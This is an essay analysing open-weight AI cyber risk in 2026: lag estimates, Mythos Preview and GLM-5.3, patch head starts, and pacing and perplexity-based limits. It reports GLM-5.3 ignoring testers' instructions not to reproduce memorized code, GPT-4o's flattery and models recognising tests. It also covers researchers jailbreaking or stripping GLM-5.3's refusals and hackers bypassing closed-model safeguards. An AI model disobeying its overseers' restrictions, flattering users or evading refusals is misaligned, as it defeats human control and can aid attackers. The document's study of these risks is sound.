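Theft could be worse than publication in one respect, because the developer may not notice it. When a company publishes weights, defenders know that attackers have them. But a thief who wants to keep an advantage will probably not share the copy, so fewer people can misuse it.

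Distillation is hard to prove from outside. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, June 2026) reported a claim by the software company Graphistry that the Chinese developer Z.ai had distilled its model GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Graphistry had not proved this, and Z.ai did not respond. If the claim is true, OpenAI and Anthropic lost control of capabilities copied from their models, because changing those models would not affect GLM-5.2. Z.ai also could not change the copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded.

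In the earlier two-period example, almost all the value of a trial came from being able to stop afterwards. A developer that publishes weights gives up that option. People can still protect the things a copied model might attack, for instance by fixing the software flaws it could exploit. That takes time, and the time available depends on the open-weight lag, which is the delay between the appearance of the best closed model and that of an open-weight model of similar ability.

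### How far behind open models are

Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from three to ten months. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or eight points, behind the best closed ones on its general capabilities index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, or about seven points.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cyber ability of two open-weight models with that of earlier closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, whereas models from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind in its internal tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one of the same models in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The newest estimate,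 in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an Epoch index made up only of cyber tests.

| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | General ability | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber ability | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
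| AISI | Long attacks on mock networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures conflict even on whether open models lag further behind in cyber ability or in general ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cyber tasks. Epoch's two indexes suggest that the lag is larger in cyber ability.

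This is partly because cyber ability consists of several abilities. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, with five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. AISI also ran GLM-5.2 ten times on the 32-step mock attack described earlier, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI considers this comparison weaker than the one based on short tasks because it used fewer mock networks than tasks.

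Another part of the explanation is that the leaders advance in steps. Suppose an open model matches the best closed model, and the next day a closed developer releases one that scores eight points higher. The open model is now eight points behind, but only one day behind. This may be why Epoch's general figures look inconsistent. At 15 points a year, an eight-point gap should take more than six months to close, not four.

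Claude Mythos Preview was a step of this kind. Epoch AI estimates that its cyber ability was about seven months ahead of the trend when Anthropic announced it. The open models AISI tested were catching up with the closed models of February, before that step, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether later open models would match Mythos Preview. So Barry's figure of 6 to 7 months does not show that the lag has started to widen again since AISI saw it narrow. Barry and AISI used different tests on different models, and no one has published a long series measured in the same way.

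### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release. Instead, Anthropic gave selected companies and organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. It expected other developers to reach the same level of capability soon, and some to be less careful about who used their models.

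*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws.

Repairs were much slower. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* looked at Anthropic's public records in June, about ten weeks after the announcement. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which publish their code and often rely on volunteers to maintain it. It had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 of them, and the projects had patched 97 of the flaws, or 6%. Some of the reports were probably only days old, so the figure understates how many flaws the projects would eventually fix. But the maintainers also had to check every report, separate the dangerous flaws from the harmless ones, and deal with reports from everyone else using AI to look for bugs. The lead developer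 of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, said security reports had doubled in a year.

In July it still seemed that defenders might have plenty of time. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported that Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, had just seen GLM-5.2 beat Claude models at finding one common type of flaw. But he told the magazine that "nothing open-weight is close to" turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit.

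### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise, so distillation alone cannot explain its ability, whether or not Z.ai used any.

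Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent registration requirement that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their strongest hacking models.

Two weeks was too short to fix what the model had found. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that four days after the announcement, Z.ai's public ledger listed 2,436 findings. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them and was keeping the rest confidential. Many of the findings may be harmless. Noze notes that in the research behind CyberGym, one of the tests on which Z.ai reported a score, people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only nine new vulnerabilities.

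On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment that called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues note in Anthropic's own assessment, published on 29 September. Anthropic had GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview attack V8, the Chrome component that OpenAI also used in testing Astra. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On a harder internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded at none.

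The models' safeguards differed much more. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, but none of these techniques worked on the safeguarded Claude models. They also made a modified copy of GLM-5.3 that refused only 6% of harmful requests. Z.ai's safety training did work when no one tried to get around it. Under those conditions, GLM-5.3 refused about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

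Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells the kind of controlled access that it says GLM-5.3 lacks. Tom's Hardware mentions this commercial interest and adds that GLM-5.3 needs enormous computing power to run at a useful speed. Attackers can rent computers, so this requirement is less of a barrier than it sounds. In one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

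Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused nothing and completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once when evaluated by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. But leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Irregular also reviewed cases where GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, and in about 80% of them the model had drawn on code memorized in training. It may therefore be worse at finding flaws in software it has never seen.

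The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but it doesn't show that the model has caught up in hacking generally. Barry's index, which combines many tests, would place GLM-5.3 nearer the closed models of early 2026. An attacker who only needs a working exploit will care more about the V8 result than the index.

When Irregular's testers forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce remembered code, it repeatedly did so anyway to reach the right answer. Z.ai can try to train this fault out of a later version, but the copies people downloaded in August will keep ignoring such instructions for as long as anyone runs them. Irregular could only advise organisations to test how well the model follows restrictions before giving it more access.

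### The October disclosures

About two months after Z.ai published the weights, serious software flaws and attacks came to light so quickly that some security professionals called the month "Black October". The most alarming flaws were in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites whose language is known. The PHP project announced an emergency update on 20 October and released it the next day. The US National Security Agency urged website owners to install it immediately or take their sites offline. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*. The number that succeeded is unknown.

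In the same weeks, Microsoft issued its largest software update ever, covering more than 1,400 flaws, and reported that a hacker had used an AI tool to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) reports that Epoch's count of significant flaws reported by some of the largest software makers and projects rose from a couple of dozen a month a few years ago to about 600.

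The best-documented discoveries came from closed models, not from GLM-5.3. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that two groups found the PHP flaws, the security company Calif using OpenAI's models and Google-owned Wiz using Google's. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody had made one work. Claude apparently helped find many of the flaws in Microsoft's update. A sharp rise in disclosures can also be good news, because it includes flaws that defenders fixed before any criminal found them.

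Mother Jones relays a report that hackers largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America using models from Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot, and Elon Musk's AI company. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, but the report does not establish whether the hackers ran a private copy or used a hosted service. The hackers also got past some of the safeguards on the models they used, so keeping weights closed was not enough to stop them.

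No public evidence shows that open-weight models caused the October wave, but public evidence probably underrepresents misuse of these models. The developer of a hosted model has logs and may publish what it finds about misuse, but if criminals run a private copy, investigators may never learn which model they used.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the danger was overblown. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". Lambert thought the release of GLM-5.3 had since tested this prediction. The model was as capable as Mythos Preview and its weights had been public for over a month, yet little seemed to have changed. He wrote that the world "would have been more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released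 Mythos Preview's weights in April.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the argument after the October disclosures. He still largely stood by it but was now nervous about it, and he wasn't sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how people maintain software. He also gave more credit to those who had predicted a turbulent period rather than a catastrophe. He did not go further partly because an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use a browser flaw, for example, a criminal must also get people to visit a harmful website.

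Lambert is right that the worst predictions have not come true. But the release of GLM-5.3 in August is an imperfect test of what would have happened with Mythos Preview in April, because by August defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months. In April they would have had no head start. How much this weakens his argument depends on how many of the dangerous flaws they had fixed by August. If they had fixed most of them, a release in April could have been far worse. If they had fixed only a few, as the June figures suggest, then the worst predictions did not come true even with most of the flaws still open, which somewhat supports Lambert. Two months is also a short time to judge by, since criminals need time to build a new tool into their work.

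### Whether the head start was long enough

GLM-5.3 was announced on 14 August, 129 days after Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April. Z.ai's two-week delay moves the date to about 28 August, which makes the head start about 143 days, or 4.7 months. That is still shorter than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic had expected rivals to take.

A head start helps only with flaws that somebody finds, repairs and gets users to patch before it ends. Suppose defenders find flaws at an even rate throughout a head start of H days, and each flaw takes r days from discovery until users have installed the repair. Only flaws found in the first H − r days are closed in time, so the share closed is:

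(H − r) / H

If r is longer than H, the share is zero.

| Discovery to installed repair | Head start of 4 months | Head start of 143 days | Head start of 10 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 75% | 79% | 90% |
| 90 days | 26% | 37% | 70% |
| 150 days | 0% | 0% | 51% |

Ninety days is a reasonable middle case. People who find a serious flaw customarily give the software's maker up to 90 days to release a patch before they publish the details, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. That is a limit rather than an average, and urgent repairs are often much faster, but users still have to install the patch once it is released. With PHP, researchers worked out how to exploit the flaws in August and the project released its repair on 21 October, so users waited roughly two months for a patch. The repair did not cover older versions of PHP,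 and volunteers did much of the work.

The table also shows that fewer flaws are closed in time as the lag shrinks. With 90-day repairs, cutting the lag from ten months to four lowers the share closed in time from 70% to 26%. The time left to find flaws falls more steeply than the lag, from about 214 days to 32, because repairs still take 90 days.

Releasing a patch can even increase the risk to people who haven't installed it, because the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch tested this with Firefox, whose developer publishes repairs to the code some time before they reach ordinary users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) calls this delay the patch gap. In the tests, GLM-5.3 could use the published repairs to build working exploits for six recent Firefox releases during that gap. An exploit that could read files on a visitor's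 computer cost about $1,000 in computing. In June, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into exploits within hours for about $2,000 each. The tasks differed, so the prices are not strictly comparable, but within months an ability that had been restricted to vetted partners was available to anyone.

The formula overestimates the value of a head start in this respect because it treats every flaw as equally dangerous until someone repairs it, but it also underestimates that value because defenders can look for the worst flaws first and repair those fastest. A head start in which they close a third of all flaws, including most of the critical ones, would help them much more than the 37% figure implies.

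Shortening r may be easier than lengthening H. After the PHP disclosures, Brockman wrote that producing the repairs had been slow and manual, and that the process would not cope with the number of flaws he expected in the coming months. According to Mother Jones, he suggested that governments might have to monitor internet infrastructure and perhaps repair other people's servers themselves. Lawfare goes further and calls keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments prepare for a world in which anyone can run a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer, by improving the security of their own and private systems. That is sensible advice for cybersecurity, where people can patch a flaw before an attack, but it would help much less against a model that made biological weapons easier to build, because nobody can remove people's vulnerability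 to those weapons in 90 days.

### What open models give defenders

During the July break-in, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's responders, so they used open-weight models instead, including GLM-5.2. Open models are dangerous because their release can't be reversed, but this also helped the responders, since no developer could refuse their requests or switch the model off halfway through.

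AISI lists other benefits of open models. An organisation can run one privately, without sending data to the developer, which matters to a hospital with patient records or a bank with an unpatched flaw. It can also adapt the model to its own work and depend on its copy, because nobody else can change or retire it. Customers of Claude Fable 5, by contrast, lost access for 18 days through no fault of their own. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, needs access to the weights.

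Open models are also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of AISI's 32-step attack cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Low prices help a small company check its code every night, but they help a criminal who wants to attack thousands of such companies just as much.

In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia but not Anthropic, signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They accepted that the risks were "real and distinct" but argued that defenders need models comparable to their attackers'.

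The argument for publishing model weights is strongest when attackers already have a comparable model, because a ban would then mostly affect people who obey it. The argument is weaker when the model is stronger than anything attackers have, because its release gives both sides the new ability on the same day, and the defenders' work takes longer than the attackers'.

Closed models can also be misused. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Unlike copied weights, though, these models can still be repaired by their developers.

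### Safeguards for open weights

Since a developer can't correct published weights, it has to find serious faults before release. One method is worst-case testing. The developer assumes that users will remove the model's refusals and try to make it more dangerous, so it does the same and measures the result. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before publishing its gpt-oss models. It trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and released the weights after concluding that even this copy fell short of its threshold for High capability.

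Worst-case testing is a better basis for deciding whether to publish a model than testing it with its safeguards on, as GLM-5.3's refusals illustrate. But the result can go out of date. In Semgrep's tests, the largest differences came more from the software that directs the model to the right parts of the code than from the choice of model. If someone builds much better software like this a year later, the published model becomes more capable than it was in the worst-case test. By then the developer can learn that its estimate was too low, but can't withdraw the model. It would be safer to publish only when the worst-case result is well below the threshold.

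A developer can also stage the release of weights, as Z.ai did by giving partners access two weeks before everyone else. By the formula above, that head start fixes no flaws unless repairs reach users in under two weeks. Z.ai could use the time to test its safeguards, but people were still able to remove them. A six-month delay would give partners time to finish many repairs, but only if no other developer published a comparable model first.

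Other companies are trying to add safeguards outside the model itself. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Tools like this are useful to a school or business that wants to run an open model responsibly, but they don't stop an attacker, who won't install them.

Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. If someone then removes the model's refusals, there is less to uncover, and an attacker would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model. This looks most promising for specialised knowledge that few customers need, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

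Hacking skill is much harder to filter out, because it overlaps with the programming skill that customers pay for. Z.ai could probably have made GLM-5.3 less dangerous by not training it to find flaws in code. But a model has to recognise a flaw to repair it, as the argument over "fix this code" showed with Fable 5. Filtering thoroughly enough to stop attackers would also make a model worse at finding and fixing bugs, including for the defenders who most need an open model.

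## Who sets the pace between versions

More time between versions gives developers longer to correct faults and defenders longer to install fixes. But delay also keeps useful tools from people, and it may hide faults that appear only in use. Two economic models of this trade-off lead to nearly opposite advice.

### When to adopt a technology that might be dangerous

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows yet whether the new technology is dangerous. If it is, disaster strikes at some unpredictable date, and some of the sectors using it then can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it more likely that the technology is safe.

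In simplified form, a sector should adopt the technology once

gain per year ≥ λ × μ × η × L

where μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which disaster strikes if it is, η is the probability that the sector can't switch back, and L is the loss from being stuck. The right-hand side is the expected loss from a year of use. If a sector can always switch back, η is zero and it should adopt at once.

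Suppose the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one causes disaster after five years on average (λ = 0.2). After five years without a disaster, the probability that it is dangerous has fallen to about 8%, and after ten years to about 3%. Every sector gains 1 unit per year from the technology, but some would lose much more than others in a disaster.

| Sector | Expected loss if disaster strikes (η × L) | Best time to adopt | When firms adopt if they bear a fifth of the loss |
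| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office software | 10 | At once | At once |
| Banking | 50 | After 4.1 years | At once |
| Power grid | 200 | After 11.4 years | After 2.8 years |

Adoption should be gradual because the sectors with the least to lose can adopt first while the others wait for evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should typically start slowly and then speed up. Private firms adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. In the example, adoption in the power grid happens more than eight years too soon. They also find that a uniform rule for all sectors, such as a single tax on the technology, would help but generally wouldn't restore the best timing.

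They also find that faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly. If the damage grows with the technology's power, a sector that can't switch back is stuck with damage that keeps growing.

Joshua Gans reaches a different conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He assumes that people learn about harms from real-world use, so they learn little by waiting. Faster adoption is then generally better, because it reveals harms and lets regulators react. The argument is stronger if people can reverse adoption.

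The two models differ on where the evidence comes from. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main model, evidence builds up over time, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. In the example, the probability of danger falls from 20% to 10% in about four years. If evidence instead built up in proportion to the number of sectors using the technology, and only office software had adopted it, the same fall would take about 12 years. If no sector had adopted it, the probability would stay at 20%.

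AI developers learn in both ways. OpenAI needed ordinary users to discover how harmful GPT-4o's flattery was, but it found GPT-6.1 Astra's faults without releasing the model. Gans's argument is strongest for faults that many ordinary users will run into and that a developer can reverse on its own servers. It is weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the evidence from use might be an attack. Even where developers can learn only from use, a small trial may be enough if somebody can still stop afterwards, as in the earlier two-stage example.

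### Does going early prevent a later leap?

OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many of its staff thought the safest path was for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly, partly because an early start would leave "less of a compute overhang", meaning a stock of idle chips that developers could suddenly put to use. This is an argument for building AGI early, but it also supports releasing versions early, since a company that keeps training and selling models leaves fewer chips idle.

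If the computing power available for training doubles every year, eight times as much will be available after a three-year halt. A developer could use it all to train one model, and people would face a single large step instead of three smaller ones.

But a halt ends in a large jump in training compute only if chips keep accumulating while nobody may train on them. Companies build chips and data centres because they expect to sell AI, and a halt would weaken that expectation. If the stock of chips grew by 25% a year during the halt, it would only about double in three years, so the jump at the end would be no larger than a normal year's growth. Short delays barely matter in either case, since even at the usual doubling every year, the stock grows by only about 8% in six weeks.

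Releases also attract money and rivals. Within three months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, and Google announced a competing chatbot. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman wanted to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand chip production. That plan is hard to reconcile with a worry about too many chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his own company has the same effect. He writes that leading makes it easier to pull others towards safer practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

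The overhang argument is a reasonable objection to banning large training runs for years while chip production continues and then suddenly lifting the ban. But it is a weak defence of early release, because the releases helped to pay for the chips.

### What competition does to a company's rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

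This is partly reasonable, because strict limits prevent less harm once criminals can use an equally dangerous model. But under the clause, everyone who adopts a similar rule would compare their safeguards with those of the least careful developer, and safeguards stronger than those may still not be very protective.

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company that pauses alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead, but the new rule removes the commitment to pause when competition is closest, which is also when the pressure to compromise on safety is greatest. The lead on Epoch's capabilities index has changed hands about every seven weeks, so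 a developer may rarely have a significant lead.

Whether an agreement would help depends on what a developer gains by breaking it. Suppose two companies each choose between waiting for better safeguards and rushing ahead. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both wait and 1 if both rush. If only one waits, it gets 0 and its rival gets 2. If a company thinks its rival will wait with probability q, it can expect 3q from waiting and 1 + q from rushing, so it should wait if q is at least one half. In this case, companies mainly need reassurance that their rivals will wait, and publishing reliable information about their progress may be enough.

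If the company that rushes alone gets 4 instead of 2, rushing is worth 1 + 3q, which is always more than the 3q from waiting. Reassurance then makes no difference, because a company that knows its rival will wait still does better by rushing. Only a penalty would change its choice. The proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 differ roughly in whether they rely on reassurance or penalties.

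### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei first called for slower progress in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together. He also proposed that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls. He still considers a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

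In the November sequel, Amodei asks for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he thinks self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. Under his proposal, companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.

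His most unusual proposal is a mandatory wait before AI can be used to build more advanced AI. After finishing a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to create the next frontier models, though it could use the model for safety work immediately. An agency could extend the wait. According to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already has a 14-day version in place.

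The proposal would cover internal models, which a rule about releases would not. A 90-day wait would limit a company to using about four new generations a year in this way, even if AI could help to build one every few weeks. The wait would be too short for a fault that takes five months to find and repair, unless the agency extended it. A developer could also keep using its older models to speed up research. The proposal's effect would depend heavily on how the law defines "much more capable", since a company might split one large advance into several small ones that each avoided the wait.

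Anthropic has also delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. According to Diario TI, the company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. This is a good use of a delay, but Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them under competitive pressure, as it dropped the pause pledge.

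Some critics consider the plan far too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the plan. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic pushes other companies to copy its good practices. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by staying at the front, Anthropic also pushes them to race towards superintelligence. He adds that by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

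### OpenAI's evolving limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and say developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

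Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI system could slip out of human control if it were too far beyond human understanding. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that monitoring and alignment will limit progress at first, but that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to become.

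Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one did not. Stephen Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title as the essay, calls the plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a little harsh, because a limit that rises can still hold a developer back if the developer must first meet a fixed condition and somebody else judges whether it has. OpenAI suggests that the condition for passing the first threshold should concern whether people can still monitor what models do, which at least identifies something to test. But Downes has a point until the companies agree on a test and on who will judge the results.

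According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's plan differs from Amodei's mainly in who decides, since OpenAI relies on agreement between companies and Amodei on law. However, Lehane (2026), writing on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules that depend on a model's capabilities, and for shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

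OpenAI's more immediate complaint is that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It says its September training pause came at a "real competitive cost". In the two-company example, better information about rivals could solve this problem if the gain from rushing alone is not too large. OpenAI has begun publishing a measure of its progress that it hopes other companies will adopt.

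### Could perplexity mark a dangerous ability?

The measure is perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the tokens that actually follow, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would score 0, and one that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Developers measure this score on text kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what AI can do comes from getting better at predicting tokens, and that later methods mainly put that ability to use. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores even though they might help competitors.

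The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that OpenAI observed as the score fell. The probabilities below follow from the scores if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
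| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A run of answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Expected to bring new abilities, as yet unknown |

Small differences in the score matter because they compound with each token. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was only 0.08, but over 100 tokens, GPT-4 assigns the real text about 3,000 times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

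There is some evidence that perplexity is a useful measure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3, after a long period of little change. The first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity was also from that generation. A company tracking its models' perplexity would have had a reason to look harder for new dangers at about the right time.

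During the long period when the score barely changed, though, it would have been falsely reassuring. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, despite being almost three years apart. In those years OpenAI's models learned to reason at length and use tools, and they became far better at mathematics. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have blocked none of this. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its score.

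Like Epoch's index, the score can also hide progress in a narrow and dangerous subject. Suppose one token in a thousand comes from texts about making pathogens more dangerous, and a model's average score on those tokens improves from 2 to 1. This is a huge gain in that subject, but it lowers the overall score by only 0.001.

People also can't tell from the score which ability will come next. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance what would appear at each level. He expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's response that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

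Equal steps in perplexity are probably not equal steps in ability either. Part of any text is unpredictable, so the score has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, and going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of it. A rule that allowed progress in steps of 0.08 would therefore permit larger and larger gains in ability.

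Comparing scores between companies is harder still. They split text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If the same passage makes 1,300 tokens for one company and 1,100 for another, two equally good models would score 0.90 and 1.06. That gap is twice the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Companies could avoid this problem by scoring the same text per character rather than per token, but they would still train on different data. Microsoft's AI chief also says the companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Outsiders can't yet verify OpenAI's figures because the company measures them on its own internal code, Diario TI notes. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI might be able to check them.

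Perplexity is also a poor way to express a limit "relative to people". Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even small models predict the next token better than people do. By that standard, AI surpassed people years ago, long before it could do most of their jobs.

The score is therefore useful for deciding when to test a model, but it doesn't measure danger. A developer could agree to stop and run a broad set of tests whenever a new model's score fell by a certain amount, and to repeat them after adding reasoning or tools. It should not treat an unchanged score as evidence of safety. Pachocki himself wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Mowshowitz lists many of the measure's faults but still wants Anthropic and Google to publish their scores, because changes within one company's family of models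 would be informative even if nobody could compare scores across families.

Pachocki thinks AI-assisted research could bring many advances in basic training in quick succession, as soon as 2027. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests, and doubts that AI's help with safety research will make up for this. If he is right, developers will have less time between versions and will need more time to correct a fault.

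### What governments can hold back

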